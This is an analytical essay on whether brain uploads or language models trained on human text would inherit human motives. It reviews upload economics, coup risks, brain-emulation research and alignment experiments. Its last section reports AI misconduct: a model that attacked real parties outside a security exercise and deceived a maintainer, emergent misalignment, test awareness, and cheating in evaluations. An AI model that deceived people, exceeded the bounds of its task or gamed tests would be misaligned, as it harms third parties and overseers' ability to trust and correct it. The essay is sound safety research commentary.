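Shulman explains how that power grab might become easier. He expects an unregulated upload economy to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related uploads whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. When wages are near subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage can drive competitors out, and uploads that accept deletion can gain one. For example, a group could save an accountant's mind when she is well rested, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold. If it triples output, the group can pay $5 an hour for a computer on which an ordinary upload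 earns only $2, so the ordinary upload can no longer afford the computer it needs to run.

Shared aims would also help a group to seize power. Suppose that a coup needs 20 officers, and that each has a 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If the officers decide independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is about 12%. If all 20 are copies of one officer in the same state of mind, they will probably make the same choice, and the chance rises to nearly 90%. Copies of an officer who would never join a coup would refuse just as reliably, so the risk depends heavily on who chooses the officer to copy.

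Relations between states could become less stable too. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would find this terrible. A superorganism might regard it as routine, since it deletes and replaces members every day and could restore its population as it built new computers. An economy that doubled every month would recover from a 90% loss in a little over three months. But this reasoning assumes only two powers. If a third stayed out of the war, the attacker would be left with a tenth of its strength and would face a rival at full strength, so deterrence might still work among several powers.

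Copies could also make treaties easier to enforce. Countries normally resist inspections because the inspectors might learn military secrets. In Shulman's scheme, each side contributes copies to a joint inspection team, which runs inside a program that both sides can check. The team can send only short, public messages, and afterwards the operators restore its members to the state saved before the inspection, so they remember nothing they saw. Shulman thinks many groups could extend such arrangements until they amounted to a world government. That would reduce the risk of unlimited competition but increase the risk that one set of bad values became permanent.

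In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Members of a team often share many values, but members of a nation share far fewer. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them. If a group uses one standard copy for every job, that copy may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. He concedes that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat better, but sees no reason for such groups to grow to cover the world.

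Hanson's reply is convincing about ordinary business, where a specialist with a contract may well outperform a loyal generalist, but it is weaker on coups. Contracts depend on enforcement by police and courts, which a group of copies might try to capture. A coup also needs close agreement among only a few thousand officials and soldiers, so the difficulty of sharing values across a whole civilisation offers limited protection.

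### Selection among modified copies

Copying could also make uploads smarter without anyone understanding how the brain works. A project could make many copies of an uploaded engineer, alter each one slightly, test them all, and use the best as the starting point for the next round. Shulman expects most alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few to improve its work. As the copies improved, they could suggest better alterations, which would make this a form of recursive self-improvement.

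How quickly this could happen depends on the hardware overhang. Suppose a project runs 100 rounds, each testing 1,000 copies for one month of subjective time. With only enough computing power to run one upload at human speed, this would take more than 8,000 years. With 10,000 times as much, the project could run all 1,000 copies at ten times human speed and finish in ten months. If each round raised the engineer's test score by 2%, the final score would be about seven times the first. Gains might not continue that long, but the example shows how a large overhang could turn an upload project into an intelligence explosion.

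The tests would measure how well a copy works, so its values could change without anyone noticing. An alteration that made the engineer care less about her family might raise her score, because she would worry less while working. If each round has a 1% chance of damaging one of her values, the chance of at least one such change in 100 rounds is about 63%. Later copies might learn to prevent further changes but might see no reason to reverse the earlier ones.

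The people who take part in uploading may also lack the caution needed to supervise it. Early scanning would probably destroy the original brain, so the first volunteers would be unusually willing to take risks. Those who then agreed to make thousands of damaged copies of themselves would be unusually untroubled by the results.

A careful project could test each round for longer, or stop once its copies were somewhat smarter than people. But a rival that tested its copies for a week instead of a month would complete its rounds about four times as fast. Shulman warns that competition could force projects to adopt changes that raise productivity even if they also risk insanity or altered values. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisations but leads to a dystopia. In Shulman's summary of the danger,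 competition among uploads could remove most happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future.

Restraint would be easiest if one organisation or a strict regulator controlled the technology. Such control conflicts with Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative preference for openness. Open technology makes it harder for one group to seize power but easier for a careless group to start breeding smarter minds. Shulman would rather shape the character of the first uploads by carefully selecting and testing them, in the hope that the groups they form keep more human values. That could help, as long as those uploads stay ahead of less careful groups.

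### What the uploads might suffer

Many of these methods would be cruel if uploads can suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, discusses the treatment of both emulated animals and emulated people. He finds the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals, so that someone who would not hurt a real mouse without good reason should not hurt an emulated one without good reason. In notes published with his review of Hanson's book, Sandberg adds that researchers have an incentive to decide that "just a simulation" feels nothing, because any other view would complicate their work. He recommends keeping an open mind, looking for more evidence and avoiding actions that people might later regret.

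Bradley and Saad describe what the wrong decision might involve. In their story, the company that makes Emma uses stress, anxiety and fear to suppress her unwanted thoughts. It erases her memory when she makes bad choices, and finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just returned from a pleasant holiday. Before her general release, copies of her spend about 10 billion subjective years in tests. That is more than everyone now alive, combined, will experience in the next year, so if Emma is conscious, the harm could be enormous.

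Hanson is confident that there would be very many uploads and that their lives would be worth living, and he counts this as a reason to develop the technology sooner. But an economy that selects workers for accepting their conditions would produce many who say they are content, whether or not an outsider would think their lives good. Their reports would therefore be poor evidence of whether their lives are worth living.

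### Whether uploads would bring a slow takeoff

People would have years to adapt to uploads mainly in the period before uploads become cheap enough to employ. In the worked example, that period lasts 20 years if computing power is the last prerequisite for uploading to be ready, and it doesn't exist if neuroscience is the last.

The rest of the takeoff could be fast in either case. By Christiano's economic test, the line between a slow and a fast takeoff is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. If companies spend the same amount on uploads each year while the price of computing halves every two years, upload output grows by only about 40% a year, which is slow. But once uploads are profitable, companies have a strong reason to spend more. If their spending rises tenfold in a year, upload output rises about 14-fold. A gradual start gives people time to prepare, but it does not ensure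 that the rest is gradual.

The period of upload labour might also be short. Sandberg notes that critics have suggested Hanson's world could soon become something far more radical, in which automation and software workers reinforce each other.

All these scenarios are more favourable if uploads come before other advanced AI. Respondents to a survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect emulations soon, and thought that if they ever arrive, they will probably do so in the distant future, after AGI, or both. By then companies would own vast numbers of chips bought for other AI, and that AI might have sped up both scanning and neuroscience. Computing power would probably not be the last technology needed for uploads to arrive, so the main reason to expect a slow takeoff from them would be gone. That reason would still hold if a faithful copy of a brain needed so much computing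 power that even those chips could run only a few copies.

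## Laboratory progress on brain emulation, and whether it could come first

The scenario studies assume working uploads. The largest adult brains that anyone has mapped completely are those of fruit flies, and nobody has faithfully emulated any animal, even a worm with 302 neurons. Whether uploads could come first depends on how much work remains and how quickly other AI advances.

### From a living brain to a running copy

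Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how a team would go about emulating a brain. The steps are roughly these:

1. Record the living brain. Measure when its neurons fire, and how the rest respond when researchers switch some of them on or off.
2. Preserve the brain after death with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
3. Scan it, usually by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging each slice with an electron microscope.
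4. Trace the wiring. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes.
5. Give each cell its behaviour, in the form of equations for when it fires and how its connections change with experience.
6. Run the model in a simulated or robotic body, so that what it senses depends on what it does.
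7. Test it against the original, using recordings that the team held back when fitting the equations.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. They call a model that only matches the original's outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The case for uploads relies on the upload inheriting a person's motives, so it requires an emulation in this sense.

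### How much of each brain researchers have mapped

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. They used software to trace the neurons in microscope images that another group had released, and fly laboratories, trained proofreaders and volunteers corrected the result. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord (the insect equivalent of a spinal cord) of a male fly, with 166,691 neurons in total. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image a volume smaller than a half-millimetre cube, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years.

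Even these maps have gaps. In the male fly, Berg and colleagues could assign 94% of the sending sides of synapses to a proofread neuron, but only 42% of the receiving sides. The map includes nearly every neuron, but both ends are known for only about 40% of the synapses. Strong connections, which involve many synapses, are largely consistent from one fly map to another, so the gaps matter less for them than for weak ones.

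| Nervous system | Neurons | Human brain compared with it | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worm (*C. elegans*)** | 302 | 285 million times as many | All, in several animals |
| **Fruit fly, female brain** | 139,255 | 618,000 times as many | All |
| **Fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord** | 166,691 | 516,000 times as many | All |
| **Mouse brain** | 70 million | 1,200 times as many | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% |
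| **Human brain** | 86 billion | | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth |

The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded brain activity and then mapped the same tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports recordings from about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. The map of the surrounding tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Modellers need data on both activity and wiring, and it is extremely rare to have both from the same animal. The human sample is much less finished. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

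Brain mapping is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects a much larger drop. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons thinks five years and $100 million might be enough. That is about $1.40 per neuron, or roughly $120 billion for a human brain at the same rate. Schons expects the savings to come mainly from a gel that swells tissue until ordinary microscopes can see its synapses, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI that proofreads.

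### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Electron microscope images show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. Modellers have to estimate this, ideally from recordings of the same brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no experiment has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of a mammal's brain to remain impossible for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply those rules to large brains.

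The worm shows that even a small nervous system can be hard to emulate. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for about 40 years. But Schons explains that a crawling worm bends and swings its head too fast for software to track its neurons, so the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of their neurons.

Learning is even harder to model. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and the equations for this are decades old. Learning changes the strength of synapses over minutes and hours, and the wiring over days and weeks. To measure these changes, researchers would have to observe the same synapses repeatedly, but the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue.

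An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might stay coherent while its emotions and character drifted, much as a person's might after months on a drug. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that common antidepressants alter emotional processing, that some sedatives impair memory, and that a small difference in a single gene measurably affects how people think. Yet people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. These observations are evidence for the earlier worry that a copy could keep someone's skills but lose their motives.

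Computers are closer to human scale than the data are. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at 1/120 of real speed. But Schons notes that the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Because the connections were mostly invented, the simulation tested the computer but tells us little about the brain.

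Some projects train AI models on data about brain activity instead of copying the brain's wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the results. That is about 140 hours per person, but the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields and can't pick out individual neurons. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model of mouse vision that uses data from single neurons in the MICrONS mouse and can predict responses to kinds of images absent from its training. Both approaches may be useful for research, but they produce simulations in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

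### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company credited these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" in its announcement, excerpted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Soon afterwards, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly more modestly, as a combination of existing models and a work in progress.

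The brain model uses the female fly's wiring diagram and treats each neuron rather like a leaky bucket. Incoming signals fill the bucket while it drains, and the neuron fires if the level passes a threshold. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates its taste neurons and activity spreads through the wiring. If the activity reaches a particular motor neuron, the fly extends its mouthparts. Virtual dust similarly activates touch neurons on the antennae and leads to grooming. The brain and body models exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

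Much of what viewers saw came from elsewhere:

| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| **Connections between neurons** | A real fly's wiring diagram |
| **Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others** | Predictions by software from microscope images |
| **Firing of each neuron** | A simplified equation |
| **Link from brain to body** | A handful of neurons, with the strength of their effects chosen by hand |
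| **Leg movements in walking** | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| **Vision** | A separate model with little effect on behaviour |
| **Learning, hunger and hormones** | Largely missing |

Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The brain model sets the fly's speed and direction, and the controllers determine how its legs move. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the body, and they work in groups.

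Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls the result a "puppet effect". A body model with walking built in can turn almost any signal, even random numbers, into plausible behaviour. Carboncopies would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is not performing a task.

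A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment, reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the company's own fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

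The comparison is imperfect, because Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, while Eon says it chose its own by hand. But the experiment shows that realistic walking is very weak evidence of a faithful brain. Tests that Shiu and others ran before the brain model had a body are better evidence for the wiring. According to Schons, the model's activity during feeding and grooming matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

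The nerve cord may also matter more than the demonstration suggests. Eon's model leaves it out and uses the trained controllers instead. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map, of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. The researchers who made it found that the neurons controlling a body part usually get their strongest input from sensors in that same part, and only weak input from the central brain.

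None of this tests whether copying a brain also copies its motives. A real fly's interest in sugar depends on how hungry it is, and it can learn to avoid a smell that came with a shock. Eon's fly can't learn and has no hunger, so the same taste has much the same effect every time. Nobody can tell from a reflex like this what the animal would do to get what it wants, or whether it would still want it next week.

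In a more useful experiment, researchers would teach one of two flies to avoid a smell, then emulate both. If only the trained fly's copy avoided the smell, the emulation would have preserved something that fly had learned to care about. That would probably be harder than copying a reflex. Dorkenwald and colleagues explain that most wiring is similar enough for one fly's map to serve for others, but that the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varies a lot between flies.

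### Which would arrive first

Sandberg's 2014 simulation gives 2064 as the median date for human emulation, counting only the simulated histories in which emulation eventually arrives. It arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of these, by 2053 in a quarter and by 2080 in three-quarters. In another 20% of the histories, computers never become good enough. Including those moves the median to the early 2070s.

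The date is less precise than it looks. Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning would start at a random time within 30 years and take about a decade, and he used a much wider range for neuroscience. He advised readers to take the results with "a great deal of salt". An earlier version, which used different data on computer prices, had a median of 2059. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that this version assumed computing costs would approach a permanent floor by about 2040.

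Recent estimates are similar but vaguer. Schons expects a human emulation within "the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also suggests a few decades. These estimates are not independent, since Schons and a scientist at the Allen Institute worked on the same 2025 report. The website for *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) suggests that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, are increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

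AI is advancing much faster than brain emulation. Researchers were already discussing this problem in 2023. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a talk by Sandberg with "Too Little, Too Late?" in its title and another talk called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines". According to the 2026 memo, AGI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If that is roughly right, human uploads will come first only if AI progress stalls for a long time, governments halt it, or emulation gets funding on the scale AI gets now. Such funding is unlikely before AGI, according to the memo.

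AI could instead do much of the remaining work on emulation. If AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least six months by the memo's estimate, and more realistically over a year. Some steps are hard to speed up. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, chemical preparation of a brain takes weeks, and a careful team would emulate a mouse before it destroyed a human brain. If takeoff lasted weeks, uploads would arrive after the important decisions had been made, though a delay of a year or two might not matter much if takeoff lasted a decade.

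The first uploads might also be few, even if AI chips are plentiful. The memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of chip AI companies use, mainly because storing the state of every synapse takes so much memory. It projects that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per upload, that entire supply could run 5,000 uploads, and probably no faster than about five times human speed.

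This is far short of a thousand copies running at 100 times human speed. If the estimate holds, there would be little hardware overhang and the first uploads would have little effect. The author made many of these calculations with an AI model's help and calls them rough. They could also be far too high if someone finds a simpler way to do what a brain does. One estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is about a thousand times lower than the amount a detailed biological model needs.

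### The dispute over partial emulations

Even if uploads come too late, research on them could affect which AI comes first. The 2026 essay that warned about copies that are only nearly right also argues that emulation research is harmful by default. Some parts of a brain are easier to model than others, so a project would produce partial brain emulations long before it could copy a person.

Suppose a team works out how the cortex learns so much from a few examples, but not how people come to care about one another. The team can't make an upload, but an AI company has the staff and computers to quickly use the learning rule in its next model. The author concludes that solving anything from 5% to 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most serious projects would end up in that range.

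The essay considers several ways to avoid this. A single project could keep its discoveries secret until it finished, but the work would take many years, and the author doubts that so large a project could prevent leaks. A team could copy a brain without trying to understand it, though most ways of making emulation affordable depend on understanding. A team could also leave out the slow changes behind learning, which are probably the most useful to AI developers, but the resulting emulation would be unable to learn and about as useful as the language models companies already have.

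There is some evidence that companies want such discoveries. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, employs a neuroscientist who has talked about finding the brain's "core algorithm". There is weaker evidence that emulation research would produce these discoveries. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The essay's author replies that neuroscience has contributed little so far because it has not yet made much progress.

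Both could be right, since the danger would be small now and grow as emulation came closer to working. The benefits are also small for now. The memo estimates that the same $100 million would make uploads arrive about nine days sooner after AGI, which would matter only if governments had paused other AI and the pause was about to collapse. The memo also advises against large investments in emulation, mainly because they would achieve so little.

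A researcher who works on how to give brain-like AI good motives agreed that a project aimed at full human emulation would probably do harm, but defended *connectomics*, the mapping of the brain's wiring. The researcher argued that the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, and that laboratories have studied it in small samples for years, so a map of the whole brain would add little that AI developers could use. Innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion, depend instead on a few thousand small groups of neurons in other parts of the brain, each with its own wiring. Biologists carefully describe about ten of these groups each year, so at the present rate the work would take centuries. A whole-brain map would help them choose which groups to study first.

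A company can build a capable AI without knowing how compassion works. But people who want an AI to have something like compassion could learn a lot from the brain circuits that produce it in humans. They might be able to give an AI human-like motivations without copying any particular person.

The essay's author was less certain that connectomics would do harm, but remained wary because others have justified risky AI research by promising that it would help safety more than capability, often with poor results. Funders have also struggled to tell which projects would do so. The author doubted, too, that research safe enough to share would reach the hardest parts of alignment, such as how a mind keeps its values while it changes itself. This disagreement stems from their strategies. The essay's author mainly wants to delay AGI as long as possible, while the defender of connectomics expects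 delay to fail eventually and wants alignment solved by then.

The defence of connectomics is fairly convincing because it explains who would gain from each kind of knowledge, whereas the essay treats almost all progress towards emulation as dangerous. But a wiring map does not show which neurons are involved in compassion, and The Transmitter notes that researchers have already found mismatches between wiring and function in flies and worms. Knowledge of human drives would also be most useful for an AI that learns from rewards roughly as animals do. Even if Schons is right that a mouse map would take only five years, it might be finished around the time AGI arrives, with most of the interpretation still to do.

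## Experiments on whether AI trained on human text acquires human motives

Even if uploads arrive too late to matter, AI might get human motives from human writing, which every large AI company already uses for training. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, are therefore a partial test of the human-template idea.

Developers build a language model in two stages. During *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. During *post-training*, the developer turns it into an assistant by rewarding some responses and discouraging others, often through reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why pre-training teaches a model about people. In the paper's example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend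 her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent David's ambition and his friendship with Linda.

Copying a brain is very different from training a model on text. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, learning from text produces a simulation rather than an emulation. A model trained on a careful safety researcher's emails may predict that she apologises after missing a deadline, but her upload would apologise because it has the guilt or kindness that made her do so. The model and the upload might act differently in a situation she never wrote about, such as a real chance to seize power.

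A pre-trained model can also imitate many people, whereas an upload copies one. Its training text includes the words of saints, fraudsters and fictional murderers, and post-training has to bring out one of these characters. Experiments on language models are therefore direct evidence about AI that learns from text, but only indirect evidence about uploads.

### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic propose that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters the model has already learned to imitate. They credit earlier writers with the idea. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

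Some of the evidence comes from behaviour that no developer would reward. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. The goal it gave was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI disaster. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training taught the model this goal. Human writing can therefore give models bad motives as well as good ones, or at least teach them to express such motives.

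Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that was stronger in versions whose training had made them behave badly. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. Lu and colleagues found that a pattern distinguishing the helpful assistant from other characters already existed before post-training.

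These results are fairly good evidence that models reuse human concepts when they play the assistant. They may overstate how much models do so, because researchers may find it easier to recognise patterns from human text than patterns that post-training creates. A model can also use the concept of a human drive without having that drive, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

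Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything besides the character a language model plays has goals. On one extreme view, the model runs the character as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the character is a mask for a model with alien goals.

An experiment with a coin toss suggests that post-training changes more than the assistant character a model plays. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user promises a harmless maths problem if a coin lands heads and a very harmful task if it lands tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the version from before post-training typically gave the two about equal odds. The user reports the toss, so the assistant's preferences should not have affected the result. The preference that did affect it was a decent one, but a worse one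 might influence the model's output in the same way.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow setting makes it behave badly in many others. In the best-known case, they trained a model to answer simple programming requests with code that had security holes. When they later asked it about unrelated subjects, its answers expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

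According to the persona theory, training on insecure code makes a malicious character more probable because a person who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious. The theory also predicts that the effect will disappear if the code no longer suggests malice. Two teams tested this by keeping the same code but changing the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. The model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

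This comparison is the best evidence that models learn character traits together, because the bad code was the same in both cases and only its apparent meaning changed. The effect extends beyond morals. Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as a late-nineteenth-century writer might have.

The damage does not spread evenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Developers might therefore be able to predict where the damage will appear, even if they can't easily prevent it by changing the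 learning schedule.

Companies may accidentally reward bad behaviour during training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August 2026 study in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat during training later engaged in more serious misconduct. This study is closer to ordinary development than the insecure-code experiment, because companies rarely set out to teach bad behaviour, but a programming test with a loophole rewards any model that exploits it.

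AI may also acquire good character from its training text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the pre-training text. The finished assistants behaved better or worse accordingly.

Much of this evidence consists of models' answers to questions, and a model that talks like a film villain may be much less dangerous than one that quietly makes plans. The explanation also fits uploads poorly, because an upload has no store of other characters to switch to. A person can learn to write insecure code for a security course without becoming cruel. People who edit an upload's brain to improve one skill should still expect side effects elsewhere.

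### Anthropic's constitution

If models learn their character from text, a developer can try to improve that character by writing text for them to learn from. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values the company wants its general-access models to have. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the constitution relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the document in training to generate examples and to rank the model's responses.

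Suppose a user asks for help hiding a safety defect from an inspector. A model with a list of banned topics might help, because the list doesn't mention inspectors. A model that has learned why honesty and oversight matter is more likely to refuse, provided that the explanation affects its behavior as well as what it can recite.

The constitution deliberately keeps some human-like qualities in Anthropic's models. Anthropic expects the models to draw on human concepts anyway, because so much of their training text is human, and thinks some of these qualities may be "actively desirable". Marks and colleagues see the document partly as a way to create a new kind of character, because many fictional AIs are bad role models. They also want models to have traits that are rare in fictional characters, such as comfort with being switched off or modified, and the ability to work with many copies of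 themselves.

A character written in this way might be easier to correct than an upload, but it would lose some of the advantage Salamon sees in uploads, which is that human behavior is relatively familiar. Nobody has long experience of a mind that is warm, honest and unconcerned about being switched off, so the further a developer departs from ordinary human character, the less human history helps to predict how the character will behave.

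### Replays of the July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has compared what models say about an attack with what they do. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a security exercise on a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived the project's maintainer, whom it described as part of the simulation. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

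In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access, using a simulator to produce the responses the model would have received. During long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the original run just before the attack and added to this summary as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

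After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

The explicit order therefore worked much better than the facts did. A decent person should need only to learn that the victim is real and uninvolved.

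Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

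Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a kind of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

People also condemn an action and then do it, or find reasons why a rule doesn't apply to them. So the replays are not evidence that training on human text failed to give the model human motives, since it may have picked up human faults along with human values. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect instead that training favoured finishing the task, but they lacked the details of Mythos 5's training needed to check this. For the same reason, the incident is weak evidence about how well Anthropic's constitution works.

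A second test used 100 simulated security exercises and eight models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver an attack on someone outside the exercise, and the main reason given in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
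| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver an attack, but mainly because it met or expected obstacles. A stronger model with the same character might get past them, so GPT-5.5's 0% rate is weaker evidence of good character than Claude Opus 5's 1%.

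The newer Claude models had low rates, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet.

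Both problems could affect the screening of uploads. Mythos 5 would have passed an interview on some of the questions it got wrong in practice, and the newer models seem to recognise staged temptations.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Models also break rules when little is at stake. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. When a user challenged them, the models called their rule-breaking wrong less than half the time, according to the news site CyberScoop. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers blamed developers' training methods.

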